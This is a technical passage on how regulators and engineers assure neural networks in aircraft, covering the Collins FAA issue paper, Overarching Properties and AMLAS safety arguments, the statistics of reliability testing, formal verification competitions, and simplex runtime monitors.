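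Collins began by submitting a white paper in three parts. The first described the network, its intended use and its operational design domain (ODD). The second explained where the training data came from, how the company selected them, and which tools and settings it used for training. The last gave test results for accuracy, reliability and compliance with the function's requirements.

The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could show compliance, and recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper under project number SP06883WI-Q. The paper applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for types of equipment. Being a small part of a larger program did not exempt the network from any of the usual assurance.

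Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, list the kinds of evidence but not the accuracy the FAA required or the number of test cases. Another company could copy the white paper's outline, but it would have to negotiate its own figures.

### Has anyone approved a product?

An agreed means of compliance is a plan for showing that equipment is acceptable. Collins would still have to produce the evidence and obtain the FAA's authorisation for the unit that contains the network. An aircraft manufacturer or modification company would then need approval to install it. Neither Bezzecchi and colleagues nor Evans reports any of these steps, and Ford's remark that "we proved it could be done" refers to an agreement with the regulator. Both accounts date from 2025, so approvals may have followed, but there is no confirmed case of the network in airline service.

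In Europe, EASA has received applications from several aircraft manufacturers and equipment suppliers. It handles them through special conditions and certification review items, its counterpart to issue papers. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025, but they do not name the products, and their forecast is weak evidence that EASA granted the approvals.

Which product counts as the first also depends on the definition of AI. The FAA's roadmap mentions ACAS X, the latest set of collision-avoidance standards, whose risk models came from machine learning. The result is numerical tables rather than a neural network. More ambitious functions are still in development. The air taxi company Joby uses machine learning for navigation without GPS, obstacle detection and terrain awareness, and has demonstrated an aircraft stopping by itself for an object on a taxiway.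 Daedalean has demonstrated its landing system in flights with FAA staff.

### Six characteristics of the finished model

In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics that it expects applicants to turn into requirements and then measure on the model they install. The list is not a regulation. The definitions below follow Bezzecchi and colleagues, while the requirements are invented examples for a cruise-level network:

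| Characteristic | What it measures | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Agreement with the expected answers in the data used to build the model | Within 500 feet of the conventional calculation in 99% of those cases |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside its ODD (intended) and outside it (unintended) | A recommendation for every valid flight and a blank display for anything else |
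| Expected error | Statistical error when the model makes predictions | Average error below 300 feet on new flights |
| Confidence | How good the output is, as a statistical statement | 95% confidence that at most 1% of recommendations are more than 1,000 feet out |
| Sensitivity | How much the output moves when an input changes slightly | A 1% change in aircraft mass moves the recommendation by at most one level |
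| Data completeness | How well the data cover the valid inputs | Cases in every combination of mass, temperature and wind |

An applicant needs both precision and expected error because a model that had memorised its examples would do very well on precision but badly on new flights. Confidence depends on the amount of testing. Suppose 80 of 10,000 independent test flights produce a recommendation that is off by more than 1,000 feet. The observed rate is 0.8%, and a standard calculation puts the true rate below 1% with 95% confidence. With 8 bad recommendations in 1,000 flights, the observed rate is the same, but the upper limit rises to about 1.4% and the model fails the requirement.

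The sensitivity requirement needs careful wording for this function. Airliners cruise at fixed levels, typically 2,000 feet apart for traffic in the same direction, so a small change in mass can shift even a perfect model's recommendation by a whole level. A correct model would therefore fail a requirement that forbade such jumps. The engineers could allow a jump of one level, or measure sensitivity before the software rounds the answer to a usable level.

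The cruise-level network suits these measurements unusually well because a conventional calculation can supply the right answer for any flight. If the data contain no heavy aircraft in very cold air, the engineers can calculate some examples. Dividing each of five inputs into ten bands gives 100,000 combinations, so ten examples of each would take a million calculations. At one second per calculation, 20 computers would finish in about 14 hours. No such calculation exists for a camera system, so somebody has to collect and label the pictures. The Collins case therefore provides little guidance on how the FAA would judge data completeness for a network that detects obstacles.

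The six characteristics also don't specify how good a model has to be. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA paper meant to help the FAA write its guidance, gives a longer list of evidence that covers the model's requirements, data, architecture, conversion and integration into the aircraft. It leaves for later how much evidence is enough for a given level of criticality. The FAA and an applicant can agree on a figure at level D with little risk, but at level A they would need a much better reason for the figure they chose.

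### Arguing from three properties

For functions that do not fit the usual software standards, the FAA and NASA are considering a means of compliance based on the Overarching Properties, the scheme that Redman and colleagues examined in 2020. An applicant would have to show that the product has all three:

- **Intent:** the written requirements correctly and completely capture what people want from the product.
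- **Correctness:** the product meets those requirements under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** anything in the product that the requirements do not call for has no unacceptable effect.

The applicant makes a claim for each property, lists the premises that would make the claim true, and attaches evidence to each one. For the altitude adviser, one premise under correctness might be that the converted network in the aircraft's computer meets its accuracy requirement on data its developers never saw. The evidence would be the test report and a record of who had access to the data.

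The FAA's roadmap describes innocuity as the largest challenge for AI. Nobody can identify the part of a neural network that produces behavior beyond what was intended.

### A test at level A

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) applies the Overarching Properties to runway alignment, a much harder function than choosing a cruising level. GE engineers did the work under FAA sponsorship, but it is not FAA policy. They had already tried the method on a level D function and wanted to see whether it would also work for a function whose failure could be catastrophic.

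The hypothetical system keeps an aircraft's nose pointed along the runway after touchdown, for example when the pilots are incapacitated. It has three cameras, on the nose and each wing. Each camera feeds its own filter, which should reject images unlike the training data, and its own network. Each network estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline and the angle between its nose and the runway. A flight management computer combines the three pairs of estimates and sends steering commands to the autopilot.

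The engineers used an existing network model and public data from a flight simulator. The data set has about 179,000 training images, all of one simulated Cessna on one runway. Software crops each image and shrinks it to a grid of 8 by 16 pixels, so the network needs only about 2,300 parameters. Its combined squared error was between 2.7 and 3.7 on test images from the morning, the afternoon and overcast conditions, and 15.7 on those from the night. This measure adds the errors in distance and angle, so it does not show how far the aircraft might stray from the centreline.

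Paul and colleagues started the argument with a hazard assessment, which found that the aircraft could lose steering or steer the wrong way. They traced these failures to missing or misleading data from the three camera units, and from there to the networks and filters. A network might misread a slightly distorted image, or a filter might reject so many unfamiliar images that the network produced nothing. The team then wrote requirements to address such causes, including one that the training data include every known natural variation that could affect the output.

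The premises for intent cover the requirements and the development data. The data must suit the expected conditions and contain no incorrect or malicious samples. The premises for correctness cover training, testing and the version of the model on the aircraft's computer. Development and the final checks must be logically independent and share no data. For innocuity, the applicant must identify every failure condition of the component and address each with a requirement on either the component or the equipment that receives its output. If every failure condition has a remedy, no hidden feature of the network can cause unacceptable harm.

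At level A, the team had to change its earlier argument. A network is never right all the time, so a wrong answer to an ordinary image is normal behaviour for it, but Paul and colleagues count such an answer as a failure condition if it could contribute to a hazard. A single network cannot detect its own mistake because it has no information beyond its training and the current image, so much of the safety argument at this level depends on equipment around the network. The team used three camera units and required the flight management computer to announce a failure when all three disagree for ten cycles in a row.

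That remedy has gaps. The computer will not announce a failure if two or three networks make the same mistake, which could well happen if they were trained on similar data. All the training images came from a camera on the right wing, so the study has no results for the other two positions. The length of a cycle is also undefined. At the simulator's rate of one image per second, ten cycles would take ten seconds, in which an aircraft rolling at 60 knots covers about 300 metres. One version of the system has no human supervisor, so announcing a failure would not be enough to steer the aircraft.

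The example requirements are weak too. The network must calculate the angle to the runway, but the requirements set no limit on the error and leave out the sideways distance, so a very inaccurate network could satisfy them. Paul and colleagues treat the requirements as illustrations and say that judging the quality of the one on training data was outside their scope. But weak requirements would undermine a real argument for correctness.

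Innocuity remains the least secure property. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to prove that a list of a real-world system's possible failure conditions is complete, and their own list is incomplete. They also leave open how to define an unfamiliar image for the filter, how to assign a failure probability to a network, and how to check whether data represent a complex environment. An applicant would need to answer these questions to support the premises with adequate evidence. The study sets out what an applicant would have to prove at level A but does not show that such proof is possible yet.

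### AMLAS

AMLAS, a method that Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021, also produces a written argument. It divides the work into six stages: setting the scope, writing safety requirements for the model, managing the data, training, verifying the model and deploying it. At each stage, the developer fills in a template for that part of the argument. The result is a safety case for the machine-learning component, similar in form to the one a British nuclear operator writes for a plant.

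For the altitude adviser, the data stage of AMLAS would require the developers to justify their choice of flights as relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The same justification could support the claim of intent under the Overarching Properties, but the applicant would have to work out that it was necessary. AMLAS is therefore easier for a developer to follow. The Overarching Properties are stronger in one respect, because innocuity requires the applicant to make a direct claim about unintended behaviour, whereas AMLAS deals with it mainly by deriving the model's requirements from the hazards of the whole system.

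A company could use both methods, using the AMLAS stages to produce evidence for the three properties. The committee behind the joint standard ED-324/ARP6983 also drew on AMLAS, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. Neither method sets a minimum accuracy or amount of data, so the regulator still has to judge whether the argument is good enough.

### The Nimrod Review and confirmation bias

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot-air pipe, a danger that had been in the design for decades. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser, and it should have identified the danger.

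Charles Haddon-Cave's Nimrod Review (2009) found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE Systems had left more than 40% of the hazards open when it presented the work as finished.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected more broadly in 2011 that people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and to overlook or explain away contrary evidence. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. Leveson would rather have engineers search for ways a system could cause harm.

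Developers of trained models have many opportunities to favour the answer they want, even when they act in good faith. They choose the test cases and the measure of error, and after a bad result they can decide that the case lay outside the ODD.

Defenders of safety cases reply that Haddon-Cave wanted to keep them in a better form. He proposed calling them "risk cases", making them shorter and easier to understand, and having the people who know the aircraft do more of the work. Conventional certification does not prevent wishful thinking either. Boeing's assumption about how pilots would respond to MCAS showed this. An explicit argument at least gives critics specific claims to challenge. Readers of the runway-alignment study can see that its requirements lack an error limit, but they might miss the omission in a test report with a good score.

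Engineers can also include in the argument reasons it might be wrong. Späth and others (2025), cited by Paul and colleagues, did this when they applied the Overarching Properties to three machine-learning systems. They used "defeaters", which are specific reasons why a claim might be false. For the altitude adviser, a defeater might be that all the test flights took place in temperate climates. The applicant would have to answer it with new tests or leave it on the record for the regulator to see.

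These are good replies, but they depend on someone being willing and able to challenge the applicant. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser and still failed. The risk is greatest for claims of innocuity, because the applicant writes the list of failure conditions that the claim depends on. Before accepting such a claim, the FAA could give the model and its data to a separate team whose only task is to find failures missing from the list.

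## What testing and mathematical proof can show about a neural network

An applicant needs evidence about how the model behaves, whichever form of argument they choose. Engineers can run the model on many inputs and count the failures, or prove mathematically that it has some property for every input in a given range. Testing can show that failures are uncommon, but not that they are as rare as the strictest aviation targets require. A proof can rule out a failure across the whole range if engineers can define that failure precisely enough.

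### How much failure-free testing is enough

Suppose a component fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). If testers see no failures in n hours, they can work out how high λ could be before such a clean run became unlikely. Taking "unlikely" to mean a 5% chance gives a 95% upper limit on the rate:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

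To show a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, testers would therefore need about 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one computer. For a function that acts only on demand, such as a reactor trip, they count demands instead of hours. If the system fails on a fraction p of demands, it handles n of them without failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 10⁻⁴, this probability falls to 1% at about 46,000 demands, so testers need that many failure-free demands to show with 99% confidence that p is no higher than 10⁻⁴.

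| Function | Target | Failure-free testing for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude adviser | 10⁻³ per hour | 3,000 hours | 4,600 hours |
| Gas shutdown | 0.005 per demand | 600 demands | 920 demands |
| Reactor trip | 10⁻⁴ per demand | 30,000 demands | 46,000 demands |
| Elevator controller | 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours | 4.6 billion hours |

Simulating the 46,000 reactor trips at one a minute would take 32 days. That makes a failure probability of about one in 10,000 close to the limit of what a determined tester can show, and the British regulator is reluctant to accept a lower figure.

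These figures hold only if the tests resemble operation. Suppose a model spends 1% of its working hours in snow, where it fails once every 1,000 hours, and that no test included snow. Its overall failure rate is at least 10⁻⁵ per hour, but testing in other weather will never reveal the failures in snow. The tests must also be independent. Daedalean's 200,000 runway photographs came from about 370 approaches, so for this purpose they count as closer to 370 tests. If a system had handled all 370 approaches perfectly, the rule would show only that its failure rate was below about 0.8% per approach.

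### Ways round the arithmetic

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, looked for a faster way to quantify the reliability of such software and found none. The paper's target was a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, which is ten times as strict as 10⁻⁹ per hour. A system that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing.

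One possible shortcut is to extrapolate from the bugs already removed. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to an experimental program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 98% to under 0.1% over six stages of debugging. On that trend, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs they examined, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Extrapolation is even less suitable for a neural network, because retraining can change every weight at once instead of correcting only one fault.

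Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. However, testers cannot confirm that the failures are independent. Suppose each version fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and two fail together at 10⁻⁷ per hour, about a thousand times more often than independence would predict. A century of testing would probably not include a joint failure. The next section covers what diverse channels can still contribute.

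Butler and Finelli allow for slow systems that can be tested quickly. A function that receives one input a day but can be tested ten times a second would need only about 1.3 years of testing. The altitude adviser is a little like this. If the conventional calculation takes one second per flight, 100 computers could check 3 billion recommendations in about a year. But the weak point would be the choice of flights, because the mix would have to be realistic down to conditions that occur once in a billion recommendations, and nobody has records good enough to ensure that.

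### What earlier evidence can add

Engineers rarely start from complete ignorance. They may know that the same team has built reliable systems before, or that a similar product has worked well for years. Bayesian statistics can combine such a prior belief with test results, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out how much this helps. If t₀ hours of testing have produced no failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is:

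[(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)]ᵃ

The numbers a and b describe the prior belief. An observer with no prior knowledge can use a = 1 and b = 0. After 1,000 failure-free hours, this observer should give the system an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure.

Suppose a second observer already believes that the system has an even chance of surviving a million hours (a = 1, b = 1,000,000). The same test raises that figure to 1,001,000 hours. This observer is far more confident than the first, but had almost all of that confidence before the test.

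The prior belief therefore needs good evidence of its own, such as a development method's past success. If a method has met its target in all n previous projects, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 20 successes, the chance of failure is still 1 in 22. The formula also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no convincing measure of similarity between software projects. This is a serious problem for trained models, because the same team and training program can produce a very different network from new data.

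Prior evidence is more useful for modest targets. If an operator could justify treating a trip system's earlier record as equivalent to 20,000 failure-free demands, it would need only 26,000 more to reach the 46,000 in the table. Littlewood and Strigini expected combining different kinds of evidence to help only slightly at the highest levels. Industrial standards still use statistical testing. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends it for validating software at SIL 4, but also states that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

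### Generalisation bounds

Machine-learning theorists have looked for a guarantee based on the training data, so that developers could predict errors on new inputs without a huge test programme. The result is called a generalisation bound. One of the simplest in the textbooks is:

true error rate ≤ training error rate + √[(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2m]

Here m is the number of independent training examples, N is the number of different models that training could have produced, and δ is the accepted risk that the bound is wrong.

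A network like the one in the runway-alignment study has 2,300 parameters and is trained on 179,000 images. If the computer stores each parameter in 32 bits, there are at most 2^73,600 possible networks, so ln N is about 51,000. With δ at 5%, the last term is 0.38. A network that got 1% of its training images wrong would then be guaranteed to get no more than 39% of new ones wrong, which is useless for a safety argument. Reducing the term to 0.01 would require about 255 million independent images.

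The bound is so loose because it has to hold for every network that training might have produced, including those that memorise the examples. For a larger network, the bound can easily exceed 100%. A separate test set gives a much tighter bound because the developers have already chosen a single model, so N is 1. With 10,000 independent test images, the same formula gives a margin of about 1.2 percentage points.

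More sophisticated bounds take account of how training works or how large the weights are. EASA's two-year MLEAP project tested them, along with methods for checking data and robustness. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis wrote the final report, *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), which does not commit EASA to their views. They warn that some measures based on the size of the weights improve as generalisation gets worse.

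The team applied several bounds to three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control instructions, finding damage on aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft. EASA's *MLEAP Final report* states that the bounds were precise enough to be useful for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones, which have many layers. Even a tight bound assumes that operational inputs come from the same source as the training data, so it could not have predicted how badly Daedalean's network would perform on runways that were not in its training data.

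### Data completeness and robustness

The MLEAP team also failed to find a single measure of whether a data set is complete. It identified more than 15 factors that affect completeness and representativeness, but no tool it tried could isolate even some of them. Several methods gave useful information about images and tables of numbers, but those for speech did not. All the methods needed an expert to interpret the results. The team recommends using the ODD to plan the data, then using the trained model's mistakes to find what is missing.

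The team also questions what a single accuracy score can show. The target for the damage-detection task was 95%, which doesn't specify how the 5% of errors are distributed. A second inspection might catch most of them if they are scattered at random, but the same model will miss them again if they are all dents on one type of panel.

The team compared three kinds of evidence for robustness. Statistical tests are easiest to run but can only sample the inputs. Trials judged by experts show how a system works in realistic conditions, but they give less confidence and may suit only low-criticality functions. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof, gives the strongest results but often covers only a small region of inputs. The team recommends combining all three.

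### How a solver proves a property

To verify a network formally, engineers specify a region of inputs and a condition that the output must meet throughout that region. A program called a solver then searches the region for a counterexample, an input whose output breaks the condition. The solver either finds one, proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

Here is a network small enough to check by hand. Its input x is an aircraft's sideways distance from the runway centreline, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and its output y is the size of the steering correction:

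h₁ = max(0, x)
h₂ = max(0, −x)
y = h₁ + h₂

The engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The solver starts by calculating the range of each unit. It finds that h₁ and h₂ can each be anything from 0 to 1, so y might be as high as 2, and the proof fails. This estimate is too high because h₁ and h₂ cannot both be large at once.

The solver therefore splits the region in two. When x is between −1 and 0, h₁ is zero, and when x is between 0 and 1, h₂ is zero. In both cases y is at most 1, so the property holds for every x in the region, including values between test points. If the engineers had required y to stay below 0.9, the solver would have returned x = 1 as a counterexample.

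Each unit of this kind is either on, passing its sum through, or off, giving zero. A network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. No computer could check them one by one, so a good solver calculates ranges tight enough to rule out enormous numbers of combinations at once and splits the region only where necessary.

### The ACAS Xu networks

Since 2017, researchers have measured progress using a set of 45 experimental networks designed to replace the large lookup tables in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network has 300 units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. Its five inputs describe the positions and movements of the two aircraft. Each of its five outputs is a score for one piece of advice, such as a strong left turn or "clear of conflict", and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

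Guy Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks when they introduced their solver, Reluplex. One requires that the advice never be "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, for a total of 186 cases. The original solving times ranged from seconds to days, and some cases never finished, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

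The annual neural network verification competition runs all the tools on cloud computers of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. Seven tools took part in 2025, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, included a new technique that could more than halve the running time on some problems about the stability of controllers.

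Thirteen tools competed in 2026, and α,β-CROWN won again. Three of the tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu cases within the limit of 116 seconds per case. One of the three, PyRAT, took 1 to 6 seconds on each of the first 55. Computing time is no longer much of an obstacle for networks of this size.

The tools proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47, so the networks failed about a quarter of the checks. An applicant would have to correct the network or explain why the property was too strict. Either way, the counterexample would give engineers an exact input to study, which is more useful than a slightly low accuracy score.

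The competition's new format can also express properties that compare two runs of the same network. For the altitude adviser, engineers could try to prove that if two flights differ only in mass, the heavier aircraft never gets the higher recommendation. In 2026, the organisers added 50 checks of this general kind, called monotonicity, on ACAS Xu networks, and the tools found counterexamples to all 50.

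### Larger inputs and pictures

Tools can also prove or disprove properties of some networks with hundreds of inputs. Collins Aerospace supplied the competition with three networks, each with between 400 and 800 inputs, that estimate an aircraft component's remaining life from a series of sensor readings. Seven tools solved all 62 cases, proving the property in 45 and finding a counterexample in 17. However, most of these properties are local, so they cover only small changes around one recorded set of readings.

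Local properties are also the usual choice for images, but here the reason is that nobody can write down the set of all pictures that contain a runway. Engineers can only take one picture and check whether the network's answer stays the same when every pixel changes slightly. In one set of tests, the permitted change is 1/255 of the brightness scale, and in another, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. A proof for changes this small provides no evidence about fog, glare or an unfamiliar airport.

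Even these narrow questions can be hard to answer. In a test with 200 small colour photographs, the best tool found 127 proofs and 33 counterexamples and ran out of time on the other 40. For three networks that recognise traffic signs, the tools found counterexamples in up to 36 of 45 cases and proved none. Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but the results are modest. One such network classified 84% of its test images correctly, and a solver could prove that the answer was both correct and stable for 66% of the test images.

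A more ambitious approach puts a second network in front of the first. Researchers trained an image generator for an experimental system that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. The generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers for variations in the scene, and produces the corresponding camera image. The solver then handles four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. Nine tools solved all 60 cases built on this system. The proofs apply to generated images, so engineers would still need to show that these cover what a real camera would capture. Operators will also need a way to detect unfamiliar inputs in flight, which the next section covers.

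### Is it the right property?

Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones. Better solvers do not remove this problem. Engineers might prove that the altitude adviser never recommends a level above the aircraft's maximum altitude. This is useful, but a network that always recommended 10,000 feet would also meet that requirement, so the proof does not show that the advice is good.

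A proof about each output may also miss a fault in the sequence of outputs. A collision-avoidance network could satisfy every property at every moment and still alternate between left and right turns until the aircraft collided. To rule this out, analysts have to combine the network with a model of how the aircraft move and calculate which positions they could reach over time. Some tools can do this, but the proof then also depends on the aircraft model.

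The hazard assessment is the applicant's best source of properties to prove, because it lists the outcomes that matter. For a function with a few numerical inputs, engineers can often turn these outcomes into limits on the network's output and prove them across the whole ODD. If they succeed, they do not need billions of hours of testing to show that the network stays within those limits.

### Can anyone trust the solver?

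Solvers are complex programs and can be wrong. In the main part of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. One early-stage tool did so 955 times, partly because of a late programming error. The winner did so once and gave more than 3,100 correct answers.

False proofs are the more dangerous mistake, and they can be hard to detect. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they can refute a claimed proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. On one set of 200 image problems, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, while the overall winner reported 123. The set's designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples, so ACT's full score is weak evidence that its proofs are sound.

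An applicant who relied on a solver without checking its output would have to qualify the solver as a tool. As a better long-term answer, Ladner and colleagues suggest making solvers produce a proof that a separate program can check. The applicant could then qualify the checker, which should be much simpler than the solver. It would also matter less who wrote the solver. The developers of Vibecheck, which came second, built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. A later section covers AI that writes proofs.

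### Rounding on the target hardware

Many solvers assume that a network computes with exact arithmetic, but the aircraft's computer rounds every result. Outputs can also vary slightly with the processor and the order of additions. The competition had to change its rules in 2026 because of these differences. Under the old tolerances, one tool could prove a property while another returned an accepted counterexample to it. The organisers now run every counterexample on fixed reference software, but they acknowledge that borderline cases may still give different results on other systems.

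Engineers can allow for rounding by proving a property with a margin. Suppose a solver proves that the score for "clear of conflict" is always at least 0.01 above the lowest score when another aircraft is approaching head-on. If the engineers can also show that conversion and rounding change no score by more than 0.004, the gap can shrink by at most 0.008, and the property still holds in the aircraft. If they cannot show this, they have to verify the converted network, using the arithmetic of the processor that will run it.

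## Monitors, backups and diverse channels

When neither testing nor proof can show that a model is good enough for its function, engineers can assume that it will sometimes be wrong and design the rest of the system to handle its errors. They usually do this with a simplex architecture, in which a simple, verifiable controller takes over from a complex one that they cannot verify. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces the term to a 1998 paper on control systems.

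### How a simplex system works

Suppose a neural network steers a taxiing aircraft by finding the painted centreline in a camera image. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), the current edition of a standard known as F3269, divides such a system into five parts:

| Part | Job | In the taxiing aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Controls the aircraft in normal operation | The network that steers by camera |
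| Input manager | Checks incoming data for range and consistency | Compares GPS speed with wheel speed |
| Safety monitor | Decides who should be in control | Predicts whether the aircraft will leave the taxiway |
| Switch | Passes on commands from exactly one source | Selects the network or the backup |
| Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft in a safe state | Brakes to a stop |

Many times a second, the monitor predicts where the aircraft would stop if the brakes were applied now. If that point is too close to the taxiway edge, the monitor triggers the switch to transfer control from the network to the backup, which applies the brakes. Once the aircraft is safe again, the monitor may return control to the network. The designer has to prevent "chattering", in which control passes rapidly back and forth.

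An aircraft can still be on the taxiway when it is too late to keep it from running off. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit the wall but cannot stop in time. The designer therefore sets the threshold for triggering the backup some distance inside the limit that the aircraft must not cross.

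Suppose the aircraft taxis at 10 metres per second, about 19 knots, and its brakes slow it by 2 metres per second every second. It needs 25 metres to stop, plus 5 metres if the monitor and switch take half a second to react. If it points 5 degrees away from the centreline, it will move 2.6 metres sideways over those 30 metres. The monitor must therefore act while the wheels are at least that far from the edge. At half the speed, 0.8 metres is enough.

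ASTM also allows such a system to operate only where at least one monitor can detect trouble and at least one backup can deal with it. If the backup needs dry pavement to stop the aircraft in time, the network may not taxi the aircraft on ice, however good the network is.

### Demonstrations on aircraft

US Air Force F-16s have carried a system of this kind since 2014, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, in which the pilot takes the place of the complex function. When the system predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds while an instructor shouted over the radio. The system recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

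*Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a taxiing demonstration by Collins Aerospace in which the complex function was a neural network. Three conventional monitors estimated the aircraft's distance from the centreline, one from GPS velocity, one by looking for the line in camera images, and one from measured acceleration. The system used the estimate with the highest confidence and could order the aircraft to continue, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance, as in the calculation above, and gave the network time to find the line again.

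The engineers deliberately used badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and steered at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and steered at noon. The monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe in both cases. Cofer gives no figures for missed failures or unnecessary stops, so the demonstration shows that the arrangement can catch a bad network, but not how reliably.

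Collins later tried the idea on collision avoidance. According to Cofer, a network and a conventional planner each proposed a route around an intruding aircraft, and software predicted the outcome of each route and then selected one. The scenarios included an intentionally defective network. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (2023) describes another learned system for avoiding traffic, which its developers demonstrated live in 2021. They concluded from its relatively high number of failures that it needed a monitor.

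The most detailed flight results come from the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report 14 tests over five flights in September 2024. Their software repeatedly simulated a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and calculated the smallest margin h to any limit along the way. It then blended the two sets of commands instead of switching between them:

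command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, where λ = e^(−βh)

The constant β sets how early the backup begins to act. If β is 1, the backup has 5% of the control at a margin of 3, half at 0.7 and all at zero. In one test, the pilot tried to fly through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and a floor of 18,700 feet, and the aircraft stayed between them. In another, the software limited the commanded load to between 0.2 and 4 g. The measured load exceeded these limits by fractions of a g because the aircraft took time to respond. A human pilot flew every test, so the results are evidence about the monitor and backup but don't show how a learned controller would behave.

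### When the monitor fails with the model

Suppose a model makes a dangerous mistake once every 10,000 hours, a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, and the monitor misses one mistake in 1,000. If the two fail independently, the combined rate is:

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per hour

That meets the target for a hazardous failure condition. Now suppose that 5% of the model's mistakes happen in conditions that also defeat the monitor, such as glare that hides the centreline from both:

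10⁻⁴ × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

This is about 50 times worse and meets only the target for a major failure condition. Making the monitor perfect in all other conditions would barely change the result. A backup that fails once in 1,000 uses would add about another 10⁻⁷.

Independence is hard to demonstrate. By the rule for failure-free testing, a monitor would have to catch about 3,000 mistakes in a row to show with 95% confidence that it misses no more than one in 1,000. The model would take 30 million hours to make that many mistakes. Testers can collect failures faster by using bad networks, as Collins did, but a good network may fail in different ways.

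Separate development teams do not guarantee independence either. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a missile-defence function. In a million test cases, six programs never failed and every program was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as expected if the programs failed independently, and in two of those cases eight failed together. Several programmers had made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves.

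Networks that learn from the same data may have even more in common. Three networks trained only on morning images would all be unprepared for afternoon images. Daedalean's four separately trained copies of a network apparently sometimes agreed on images that did not show a runway.

An applicant who wants credit for several networks should count how often they fail together on the same new inputs. If two networks are each wrong on 1% of images and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 0.01%. If both are wrong on 0.3% instead, the second network is right on only 70% of the images that the first gets wrong, rather than 99%. Monitors that use other sensors, like the GPS and acceleration monitors at Collins, are more plausibly independent. Nuclear analysts avoid estimating the overlap by assuming that all channels with the same software fail at once.

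### Unfamiliar inputs and false alarms

A monitor can track the network's inputs, its internal activity, its outputs or the aircraft itself. Monitoring the aircraft has a great advantage because it does not require identifying why the network went wrong. Monitoring the inputs can give an earlier warning, but someone has to define which inputs count as unfamiliar.

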